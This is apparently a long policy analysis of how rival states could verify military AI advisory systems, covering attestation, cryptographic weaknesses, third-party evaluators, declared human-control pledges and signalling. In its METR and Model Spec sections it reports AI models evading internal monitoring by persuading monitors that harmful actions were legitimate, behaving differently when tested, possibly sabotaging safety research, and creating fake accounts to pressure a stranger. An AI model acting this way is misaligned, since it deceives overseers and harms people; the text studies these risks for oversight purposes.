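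*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a method meant to monitor everything that enters and leaves a group of AI computers without a processor that both sides must trust. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current drawn by an NVIDIA H200 chip to check what the chip is doing. These methods address whether the computers ran the declared work, not whether the resulting advice was good.

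Baker and colleagues mainly consider activities that occupy thousands of chips for months, whereas a command post might need only a few servers. They doubt that power sensors or whistleblowers would reliably reveal such a small deployment, because its power use could fall within the sensors' margin of error and few people would need to know about it. They see more promise in features built into the chips and in devices that read the traffic between them.

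### Closed networks, new versions and second systems

Those devices would have to sit inside Arden's classified network, and Arden would fear that devices approved by its rival could spy on the network or sabotage it. Baker and colleagues suggest simple, open designs that both states use, with random samples taken apart for inspection. Arden could also insist on a long delay before releasing any records, but Belmark would then be checking a system that Arden may have since replaced.

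Chips are harder to inspect than simple devices. Harack and colleagues say nobody can verify the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. If the command post's processors came from an Arden company, Belmark would have to trust its rival's supplier. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. This makes the result harder to fake, but it also makes the secrets easier to steal because an attacker needs to compromise only one of the machines.

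Every update produces an unrelated hash, whether it corrects a spelling mistake in the instructions or replaces the entire model, so the hash doesn't show how much has changed. If updates were as frequent as American policy encourages, the states would need to automate the test. Arden never reads the scenarios inside the protected machine, so the states could reuse them for each version. Schnabl and colleagues' protocol can also certify that one file came from another through an agreed conversion, and Arden might adapt this to routine updates. During a war, though, Arden would hardly delay an urgent repair until Belmark had finished testing it.

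The hardest problem to solve is an undeclared second system. Arden could run the sealed model faithfully, pass every spot check and still let its commander consult another model on a separate machine. Belmark could confirm that the tested system gave certain advice, but not that it was the only system advising the commander. The deception would carry risks for Arden. Its officers would need to practise with both systems, more people would know the secret, and with eleven minutes to decide, the officers might turn to the system they used every day. If Arden only wanted to avoid an accidental war, the protocol would also protect it from mistakes such as installing the wrong version.

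### Undisclosed weaknesses in cryptography

The seals, signatures and proofs are secure only if nobody can solve certain mathematical problems, and Belmark may suspect that Arden already can. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, which rest on different mathematics.

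Keeping the details secret gives defenders time to replace vulnerable methods. It also gives rivals of the United States a reason for doubt, because they now know that Washington has heard of weaknesses they can't examine, but not how long it has known. If a weakness allowed forged signatures, a state that knew of it could attest to any model without opening a chip. Belmark could discount Arden's attestations without proof that Arden had this ability.

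Moving to post-quantum methods would address the disclosed weaknesses, but Belmark could still fear others. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an AI-assisted attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, although the attack affected no system in use.

Some parts of the protocol are less exposed to quantum attack than others. The codes that seal the system and scenarios depend on hash functions, which the joint statement does not mention, and Arden could deliver the codes on paper without a digital signature. Rerunning logged prompts at the neutral site requires only those codes and a well-guarded building. South and colleagues' proofs are more vulnerable because they use a commitment scheme based on elliptic curves, which is not post-quantum. Attestation depends entirely on digital signatures. The states could require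 two signatures based on unrelated mathematics, so that a forger would have to break both. But chip makers might have to build the second into new hardware, and Harack and colleagues expect new chip features to take several years to spread.

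## Could a third party evaluate the system for both sides?

A sealed machine can run an agreed test, but people still have to write the scenarios, judge free-text advice and interpret surprising results. Arden does not want Belmark's experts to do this work, and Belmark has little reason to trust Arden's experts to do it. A third party might solve the problem by examining Arden's secrets and telling Belmark only the verdict.

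### Who could do it?

Civilian AI companies already invite outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks for expertise, including an understanding of how tests go wrong, and for independence, which rules out holding shares in the company or depending on it financially. It also asks for enough access to assess the risk and the freedom to publish. A military evaluator would also need security clearance and the acceptance of both rival states.

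| Evaluator | Independence | Technical skill | Clearance to see Arden's system | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden's testing institute | Weak, since it answers to Arden's government | High if Arden leads in AI | Easy | Only to Arden |
| Belmark's testing institute | Independent of Arden but serves its rival | High if Belmark leads in AI | Almost impossible | Only to Belmark |
| Neutral state | Good, unless it relies on one side for chips, trade or protection | Few neutral states have enough | Possible by special agreement | Perhaps to both |
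| International agency | Good if both rivals share control | It would have to recruit a team | Possible under a treaty | Perhaps to both, after long talks |
| Private evaluator | Depends on its funders and home country | High | Depends on Arden's vetting | Unlikely if it is based in either state |
| Joint team | Each side watches the other | High | Arden must admit Belmark's experts | Perhaps to both, for a narrow test |

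A state gives security clearance to people it expects to be loyal, so the more thoroughly Arden vets an evaluator, the more Belmark will doubt that evaluator's independence. A joint team avoids this problem because Belmark can rely on its own members, but those members would see the secrets that a third party was supposed to protect.

In principle, a neutral state or an international agency seems the best choice. International inspectorates already do comparable work on nuclear and chemical materials. But a neutral state or agency would need staff who understand the newest models, and many people with that expertise have worked for companies or governments in the rival states.

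### Governments testing together

Government institutes have tested models jointly since 2024. That year the American and British institutes tested the abilities of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in biology, hacking and software development. In November 2024 Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Commission formed an international network of such institutes. Its first joint exercise tested the open model Llama 3.1's general knowledge, tendency to invent facts and performance in several languages. An exercise in 2025 tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks.

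These exercises show that institutes in different countries can run a shared test and compare results. None of the exercises involved a system that advises military commanders. The network's founders did not include China or Russia, so no participant had to reassure a military rival.

A government institute can still embarrass a foreign developer, even one from an allied country. After UK AISI reported what Mythos 5 had done in its hacking tests, Anthropic published its own investigation. The tests themselves caused the trouble, and Anthropic notes that internet access was standard in them at the time but no longer is. If a skilled evaluator made a similar mistake while connected to a command system, the mistake could set off the crisis both sides wanted to avoid.

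### METR's review of Anthropic

METR, an American nonprofit evaluator, provides the closest evidence of what an outsider can conclude from a developer's secrets. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the danger from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. It argued that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of 15 July, partly because Anthropic's models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly.

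Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any passage but did neither, and METR changed no conclusion in response to Anthropic's comments.

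METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and doubted that the report's methods would reliably have revealed a high risk if there had been one. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) explains two of the reasons. Anthropic had used a test of covert abilities to estimate whether a model could evade its internal monitoring, but the test missed tactics such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Models later used such tactics in real incidents. Some incidents also matched a type of hidden misalignment that the report had considered unlikely, which cast doubt on that whole part of the argument.

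The internal version contained evidence that Anthropic had withheld from the public, including examples of worrying behaviour and a description of how the company's monitoring had responded. After reading it, METR judged that the monitoring was weaker, and the risk of models sabotaging safety research higher, than the public version suggested. METR recommended that Anthropic release four of the redacted items.

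A verdict like this would give Belmark limited reassurance. If Arden's system were safe mainly because it lacked some ability, the verdict might not apply to the next model. Belmark would also have to assume that Arden's redactions hid unfavorable findings, as some of Anthropic's did, even if Arden had redacted the material only to protect its sensors.

An evaluator can sometimes make up for a weak report with evidence from elsewhere. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on whether its models could automate research and development, and found the evidence inadequate. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a no. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests had since shown the model's limits, and because nobody had publicly reported the model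 automating a key field. A classified system has no public users, so an evaluator of Arden's system would have no record of public use to consult.

Later in 2026 METR received much deeper access, but more of the evidence was withheld from its readers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because it might help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that important evidence was missing. It was also free to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

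METR formed its own judgement rather than simply endorsing what the company had told it. But much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so a reader who trusted METR's honesty might still have disagreed with its judgement after seeing the same material. Arden would withhold more than a company worried about competitors, and its reader would be planning for a possible war.

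### How much access does a verdict need?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that an auditor who can only submit inputs and read outputs may miss failures and has little basis for explaining those that turn up. With white-box access, the auditor can use the model's internal activity to search for harmful inputs, study how the model reaches an answer, and retrain a copy to bring out hidden abilities. They also want auditors to see "outside-the-box" information, such as training data, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests. For Arden's system, this might include records of the times its engineers saw it recommend a strike.

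*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that evaluators need at least black-box access, because it gives concrete evidence about the actual system, works whatever the model's design, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how a system would behave in practice. That claim is too strong, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and a command post may give it different instructions from those used in the evaluation.

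METR's own work shows that black-box testing can soon become inadequate. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The results fitted the existing trend, and a little extra information from Anthropic supported that reading. For the next version, METR (2026) relied mainly on material from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, with the model's reasoning visible, and Anthropic could edit the published summary before METR approved it. That may be enough for a preliminary civilian assessment, but Belmark could not rely on a verdict based mainly on evidence from Arden.

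More recent work treats access as a matter of degree. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) weighs the assurance auditors can give against the security risk of what they see. Governance documents are relatively safe to share, but an auditor who sees only low-risk material can often judge what a company intends to do but not whether its measures work. Technical material such as model weights carries the highest security risk, but auditors can't give any assurance about the model itself without it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. A rival state would want the highest level, which requires the most intrusive access.

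Anthropic has its own three tiers of access for evaluators, as 春夏冬 describes them. Evaluators in the first tier receive only what the company chooses for a narrow question, and they need its approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can demand the removal of certain kinds of information. METR is the only evaluator so far in the third tier, where six of its people have roughly the same access as the company's own risk team. They can observe how Anthropic trains its models and how its safeguards work. They do not normally see the models' architecture, customer data or legally privileged material, and Anthropic has the final say on which information it may remove.

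Arden could match the access it grants to the claim it wants to support. Black-box access to a realistic copy would let an evaluator look for gross faults. To check a claim about which instructions officers use, the evaluator would need to visit the command post and examine its records. If Arden claimed that its system had no hidden behaviour, even full access to the weights would not be enough to verify the claim.

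### The danger of a leak

An evaluator that examined both rivals' systems would hold secrets about each, which would make it a valuable target for intelligence services. The AI evaluator METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up substantial charges. In May, other attackers probed its public-facing systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

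Companies have accepted a similar risk. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are competitors, but all four were willing to share non-public information with METR for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the danger from AI agents inside the companies. Anthropic now reduces the risk with an enforceable contract that keeps the six METR evaluators embedded at the company apart from METR's other staff. It doesn't share details of its models' architecture, because evaluators work with several companies and might reveal them by accident.

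If an evaluator breaks a contract by leaking a company's secrets, a court can award damages, but no court could repair the harm to Arden if Belmark learned which missile tracks Arden's software ignores. Arden could make the evaluator work inside a guarded site and allow only an agreed answer out. This would stop the evaluator from taking files, but not from remembering what it saw. An evaluator that tested only the software, with invented sensor data, would have much less secret information to leak, but it could also report less about how the system behaves with real data.

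### Trusting a verdict without the evidence

Suppose the evaluator keeps every secret and reports only that Arden's system passed. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) explains why outsiders might learn little from this. If an evaluator reports only a general judgement, outsiders cannot tell whether it investigated well or was too friendly to the company. Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers have to trust only their honesty and not their scientific judgement. But Arden would hire a third party mainly to keep the evidence from Belmark.

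A government can keep even its evaluation methods secret. *AISN #79*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models but is not releasing it publicly. If Arden's government did the same, Belmark could not tell which failures the tests were designed to catch.

Doubt about the evaluator limits how much any test can reassure. The earlier test, which only one dangerous system in twenty would pass, cut Belmark's estimate of the danger from 50 per cent to about 5. If Belmark sees a 20 per cent chance that Arden controls the evaluator and that it would pass anything, the estimate falls only to about 19 per cent. A perfect test would lower that to 17 per cent. Keeping the original test but halving the doubt about the evaluator to 10 per cent would lower it to 13 per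 cent, so Arden would gain more from choosing a more independent evaluator than from improving the test.

Critics also question the independence of civilian evaluators. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that some of those employees work in the same building. Gyges argues that financial auditors would have to recuse themselves over such ties, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR's public disagreements with Anthropic are evidence that it doesn't just say what the company wants. But they don't address the concern about revocation, which would matter more with a government that could cite national security to end an evaluator's access.

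Belmark could test an evaluator's skill without seeing Arden's system by setting it an auditing game, in which it looks for faults planted in open models. If the evaluator found the fault in all 30 altered models, Belmark could be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than about one in ten faults of that kind. Arden could run the same test, and would look most closely at how often the evaluator reported a fault in an unaltered model. The test would not show whether the evaluator was honest, because an evaluator under Arden's control would also try its hardest on Belmark's practice models.

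The two states could guard against a dishonest evaluator by each choosing one from a third country and accepting a pass only if both evaluators agreed. Arden would then have to corrupt both evaluators to get a false pass. But it would also have to expose its system to two organisations, one chosen by its rival. Belmark's evaluator could also block every pass by claiming to have found a fault it was not allowed to describe. The states would have to agree in advance on a narrow question with a definite answer, such as whether a named version recommended a strike in any of the agreed scenarios.

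Arden and Belmark would also need a rule for what happens if Arden withdraws access. Belmark might value a permanent evaluator partly because expelling the evaluator would be a warning. But Arden might have an innocent reason to clear outsiders from a command post in the third week of a standoff, when Belmark would be most likely to believe the worst.

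## What is a declared policy worth?

If Arden will not admit an evaluator, it can still publicly promise that a human will always decide whether to use force, whatever its software recommends. Several nuclear-armed states have already made promises like this, which cost far less than a neutral data centre or a team of inspectors. Belmark has to work out how much such a promise should change its mind.

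### What states have promised

On 16 November 2024 the United States and China affirmed that they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and Britain have a wider commitment, which they describe as long-standing policy, to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The UN General Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), quotes both.

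The word "informing" matters a great deal for decision-support systems. Software that merges radar tracks and intelligence reports informs a decision without making it, so it clearly falls under the French and British wording but perhaps not under the US-Chinese wording. The US government had used the wider wording for itself in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so the joint statement with China was narrower than published US policy. American rules below the level of these statements mostly concern the use of weapons. The defence authorisation act for 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force but does not cover decision support.

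In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and reached an understanding that extends beyond nuclear weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in a television interview, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes several versions he gave. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. Under the first version, a program that jams a radar would need a human. Under the last, it might not, unless someone counted the jamming as a major operation. Both versions also require only human involvement, which is a weaker condition than human control.

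Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Xi used the Shenzhen talks to call for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. The Business Times' *Under human control* (2026) describes Xi also urging safeguards and Trump resisting curbs at their September summit in Washington, although The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House announced a channel for AI incidents and a shared term, "super intelligence". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the November understanding will work. Chinese and American planners could both honour it in good faith and still disagree about which operations it covers.

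Votes at the United Nations are a poor guide to which states accept human control. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The resolution also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that affirm this and put it into practice. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore institute, notes that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained. The United States, Britain and France voted against a demand that closely resembles their own stated policies, and China declined to support a text that cites a pledge China itself has made.

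Positions can also change quickly. In October 2024 the United States co-sponsored the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), a draft resolution on military AI more broadly. A year later it voted against a resolution on the same subject. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the US delegation's objection that the text could lead to a global regime with centralised control over a critical technology. The United States has been more consistent on human control, which the Biden administration affirmed in 2024 and the Trump administration affirmed again in 2026. These administrations agree on little else about AI, and they may have agreed on this because both meant it or because neither thought it would constrain them.

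The Assembly put AI in nuclear command on the agenda for its 2026 session. The most recent appeal came from a separate conference on 4 December 2026, when the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

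### Cheap talk and costly signals

Belmark can weigh a pledge in the same way as a clean test record. Suppose every state with a restrained system would pledge human control, and so would 90 per cent of states with an unrestrained one. If Belmark initially sees a 50 per cent chance that Arden's system is restrained, the pledge raises that only to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9), or about 53 per cent. A signal that every state with a restrained system would send, but only 20 per cent of the others, raises it to about 83 per cent. The table also covers two more cases and a starting estimate of 20 per cent.

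| Share of unrestrained states that would send the signal | Belief afterwards, starting from 50% | Belief afterwards, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 22% |
| 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 20% | 83% | 56% |
| 5% | 95% | 83% |

Arden can't solve this by repeating the pledge. If five pledges were five independent pieces of evidence, Belmark's belief would rise from 50 to about 63 per cent. But a government that would make the first pledge insincerely would probably make the other four too, so the belief should stay close to 53 per cent.

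On these assumptions, a refusal would be far more informative than a pledge, because only unrestrained states ever refuse. Belmark should not assume this of real states, because three governments that say they keep humans in control voted against a UN resolution demanding human control, presumably for reasons that had little to do with their software.

A pledge of this kind is cheap talk, meaning a state loses nothing by making it, so honest and dishonest states can both make it. A signal can separate them only if the dishonest state would lose more by sending it. Suppose Arden gains 30 units from being believed. If a restrained Arden would lose 10 units by sending a signal and an unrestrained one would lose 60, only the restrained Arden would send it. If both would lose 10, both would send it and Belmark would learn nothing. If both would lose 60, neither would send it.

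*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make a signal credible. They can tie their hands by making a public commitment, which their own public would punish them for breaking. Or they can sink costs by spending money up front, for instance by mobilising troops. Every leader who sinks costs bears them, honest or not, whereas an honest leader who ties hands loses nothing unless circumstances change. In Fearon's model, leaders generally do better by tying hands, but this creates a greater risk of war than sinking costs does, because a leader who has made a public threat finds it hard to back down.

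Fearon's leaders mostly want to prove that they will fight, whereas Arden wants to prove that it will hold back, and its public may be more forgiving if it breaks that promise. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) tested this in a survey experiment on support for a US president. The president lost support both for retreating from a threat and for entering a conflict after promising to stay out, but lost more for retreating. Part of the difference came from how respondents treated new information. Arden's leaders would have plenty of new information after a radar warning, and a public that believed missiles were on their way would punish them very little for consulting the software too readily.

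*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies these ideas to AI and uses two further kinds of cost. A state incurs instalment costs over time, for example by accounting for its AI chips year after year. It incurs reducible costs at the start but can recover them later, for example when it invests in models that are easier to interpret and eventually benefits from them. The report also warns that rivals may misread signals, and recommends that governments include costly signals in tabletop exercises and in talks with allies and potential adversaries.

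The CSET categories are useful for generating ideas, but high spending alone would not persuade Belmark. If Arden spent billions on a test centre for military AI, a reckless Arden would gain as much from it as a cautious one, because both want software that works. Keeping most of its missile launchers at low readiness would cost Arden less and give Belmark better evidence of caution. Low readiness seriously handicaps a state that plans to strike first, but it is less of a handicap to a state that only wants to be able to retaliate, provided its missiles could survive an attack. Arden might still refuse if it feared losing the launchers while they were unready.

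### A human decides, but on what advice?

Belmark most needs to know how Arden's software orders its list of options, because the danger in the strait comes largely from that ordering. Belmark could not learn this from a pledge of human control, even a completely sincere one. The pledge covers only who chooses from the list, so Arden could honour every version of the Shenzhen understanding while its system put the strike at the top.

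The US nuclear force shows that human control can easily coexist with heavy use of AI. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), its director, Daryl Kimball, quotes the force's current commander as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission, where they help to analyse and interpret vast streams of data. Kimball worries that the resulting speed could endanger human oversight of both key decisions and the plans behind them.

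The value of having a human decide depends on how often people overrule the machine. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was usually right. When it was wrong, students often followed its recommendation even though their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. They also missed problems that the computer failed to report but that students working without it noticed.

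Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) studied a decision closer to a military one in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants briefly saw images of people, judged whether each was an enemy or a civilian, and decided whether to launch a simulated drone strike. A robot then agreed or disagreed. Its disagreements were random, yet participants reversed themselves in most of those cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. They were ordinary volunteers, and anyone would be unsure after seeing an image so briefly, but an officer looking at four ambiguous dots on a radar screen may be unsure too.

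People do not defer equally, however. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Training might therefore reduce over-reliance, but a short course could make it worse by giving officers just enough knowledge to be overconfident in the AI.

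Suppose Arden's system wrongly recommends a strike in one out of 20 false alarms. If officers accept that recommendation two times out of three, one false alarm in 30 leads to an attack. If they accept it one time in ten, one in 200 does. Arden keeps its pledge in both cases, since an officer makes every decision, but a false alarm is more than six times as likely to lead to an attack on Belmark in the first. To judge its risk, Belmark would need to know both the system's error rate and how often officers accept wrong recommendations, and a pledge of human control includes neither.

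If Belmark had feared that Arden's software could launch missiles by itself, a believable pledge that it cannot would remove the risk of a war that no person chose. The pledge would also give Belmark some reason to expect a delay, however short, in which someone like Petrov could doubt the warning.

### Publishing how the model should behave

Arden could promise something about the advice itself. AI companies already publish long documents that set out how they want their models to behave. OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024, and Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Both explain how a model should weigh competing instructions and where it should refuse. Arden's version might require its system to

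- advise against force while the evidence of an attack comes from a single type of sensor
- include at least one option that gains time
- put the strongest innocent explanation of the data next to the hostile one.

A policy like this would give Belmark far more to examine than a sentence about human control. Arden could add it to the package it seals with a hash, and testers could score the system against it. Arden's own officers would benefit even if they never thought about Belmark, because they would know what to expect from their software and could complain when it behaved differently.

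A published policy describes intended behavior, though, and a model may behave differently. OpenAI acknowledges in its Model Spec that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. The gap can be wide. Anthropic wants its models to be honest, but in UK AISI tests Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts to put pressure on a stranger.

A declared policy can also be too vague to settle a hard case. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 leading models on scenarios that forced them to choose between two legitimate principles. The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 of the scenarios. The researchers found that strong divergence often pointed to a contradiction or gap in the written policies, and the AI models they used as judges often disagreed about whether an answer complied.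 Crises often force similar choices between principles. If a policy told Arden's system both to avoid escalation and to protect Arden's forces, it would not settle what the system should advise when Arden might lose its launchers by waiting. If the system then recommended a strike, Arden could argue that the recommendation followed the policy, and Belmark could argue that it didn't.

Belmark also couldn't assume that a company's public document governs the military version of its model. OpenAI's Model Spec lets developers change many, but not all, default behaviours through their own instructions. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company says some specialised models do not fully fit it. In its 2026 strategy memorandum, the Department of War asks for models free from company usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Usage policies set rules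 for customers, not for the model's own conduct, but the request shows that an armed force may want fewer restrictions than the public gets. Arden would therefore have to publish the policy for the system its officers use.

### Missiles aimed at the ocean

States have made unverifiable promises about their conduct before. In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed that by the end of May their countries would stop aiming strategic nuclear missiles at each other. The United States aimed its Minuteman missiles at the open ocean and removed the targets from other missiles.

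Neither side could check that the other had complied with the agreement. A missile aimed at the ocean looks the same as one aimed at a city, because the target is stored in the guidance computer. The change was also easy to undo. Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer and critic of nuclear alert practices, argued that crews could restore the old targets within seconds. The agreement would therefore have given neither country any extra warning in a crisis. Arden's promises about its software are also impossible to check and easy to undo.

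Still, the agreement had some value, because a Minuteman launched by accident with an ocean target would probably have landed in the sea. This benefit required only that the Americans had changed the setting, whether or not Russia believed they had. Arden could get a similar benefit by making caution the default in its system, so that an officer would have to take a deliberate step to see options for a first strike. The default would protect both countries from a tired officer who picks the first option listed, even if Belmark didn't believe Arden had set it.

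### Promises not to strike first

A no-first-use pledge is closer to what Belmark wants, since it concerns a choice leaders would make under extreme pressure. China promised in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, at any time or under any circumstances. The Soviet Union made a similar pledge in 1982. Western governments doubted it, and East German military documents that became available after reunification showed that the Warsaw Pact had continued to practise for early nuclear use. Russia dropped the pledge in 1993. India's pledge has an exception for chemical or biological attacks, and in 2019 its defence minister said that what happened in future would depend on circumstances.

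The Chinese and Soviet pledges were almost equally easy to make, and outsiders found the Chinese one more believable mainly because of China's forces. For decades China had a small arsenal and is thought to have kept most warheads apart from their missiles, which would have made a surprise attack slow to prepare and probably visible. Soviet forces in Europe trained and deployed in ways that contradicted the Soviet pledge. The evidence for China's pledge has weakened as its arsenal has grown and, according to the Pentagon, as part of the force moves towards launching on warning of an attack. The wording of the pledge hasn't changed since 1964, so an observer who now trusts it less must be relying on other evidence.

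Even forces that make a declared policy believable don't guarantee what leaders would do in the worst case. A state that has kept its warheads in storage for 60 years can still take them out. Belmark might at least see lorries moving between a storage site and a missile base, but no satellite could detect a change in Arden's software. Arden would have to provide its own equivalent of the storage site, such as launchers that need hours to prepare, to limit what its officers could do with bad advice.

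### What a declaration can still do

A declaration can change what the speaker does, even if the arithmetic suggests it is worthless to a rival deciding whether the speaker is honest. If Arden's president promises human control, its procurement officials have a reason to reject a product that would remove it, and its lawyers can quote the promise. Members of parliament can ask the minister how the government is keeping it, and an officer who resists a shortcut can point to official policy. These effects are strongest inside an honest but disorganised government, which is where an accidental war seems most likely to begin.

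Published doctrine may even reach the software through its training data. The commercial models that cited China's no-first-use policy in the nuclear benchmark had presumably learned it from public texts. A military system's own instructions could override what it learned in training, but a policy a state has repeated for decades will be in the training data of nearly every model the state might buy.

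Declarations also help honest states avoid misunderstandings. If Arden and Belmark had both said publicly that their systems would treat a single-sensor alarm as unconfirmed, Belmark would have a better idea of how long it had to explain the weather rockets. This would help even without complete trust, as long as both states usually did what they had announced. The differing versions of the Shenzhen understanding reduce this benefit, because a rival can't base its expectations on a rule whose scope changes during a single interview.

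Breaking a public promise also harms a government, even if less than retreating from a threat does. Allies may become less willing to share intelligence, and states that supported the UN resolution would have an explicit commitment to cite. The harm depends on whether anyone could prove the breach. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an Indian analysis of the resolution, describes it as a cautious step limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. The resolution's wording is general enough that a government could nearly always say that it complies. Arden could also say that it had kept a pledge that humans will stay in control, since it could always name the officer who gave the order. A promise that the system will never show a strike option on the evidence of one sensor is much riskier to make falsely, because a single screenshot from a disaffected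 officer could disprove it.

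## Why would a state hide how its system behaves?

Governments often make promises about their AI systems without offering evidence, though a cautious state like Arden could provide it and would seem to have good reason to. When asked about AI in Britain's nuclear systems, the minister Lord Coaker pledged that human political control would continue whatever AI the country used, but would not discuss the details of command and control, according to The Canary. Such a refusal does not necessarily mean that the software is dangerous.

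### What silence protects

A rival that can predict a system's advice can exploit it. Suppose Belmark has tested Arden's system and knows that it recommends no response to four patrol boats in the disputed strait but a naval challenge to five. Belmark could find this threshold, even if nobody wrote it into the software, by running one scenario repeatedly and adding a boat each time. It can then send four boats every week and gradually take over the strait's islets without the system ever advising Arden's officers to stop it. If Belmark knew only that the threshold was between one and ten boats, with each number equally likely, sending four would carry a 40 per cent risk of a challenge.

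Belmark could exploit caution in a nuclear crisis too. If Arden announced that its system advises against force while only one type of sensor reports an attack, Belmark could plan to blind Arden's satellites first, so that only the radar would detect the real missiles. But if most of Arden's launchers could survive a first strike, Belmark would gain little from delaying Arden's response by a few minutes.

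Access to the system would also reveal more than its advice. A ranked list of options shows which weapons Arden believes are ready, how quickly it can move them and what it would hit first. The system's confidence in a warning shows how good the sensors behind it are, and a copy of the weights would let Belmark search for blind spots in private. Arden may also want to hide its strengths. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) cites research showing that a state may conceal its military strength, even at the risk of war, because an opponent that knew about it would prepare countermeasures.

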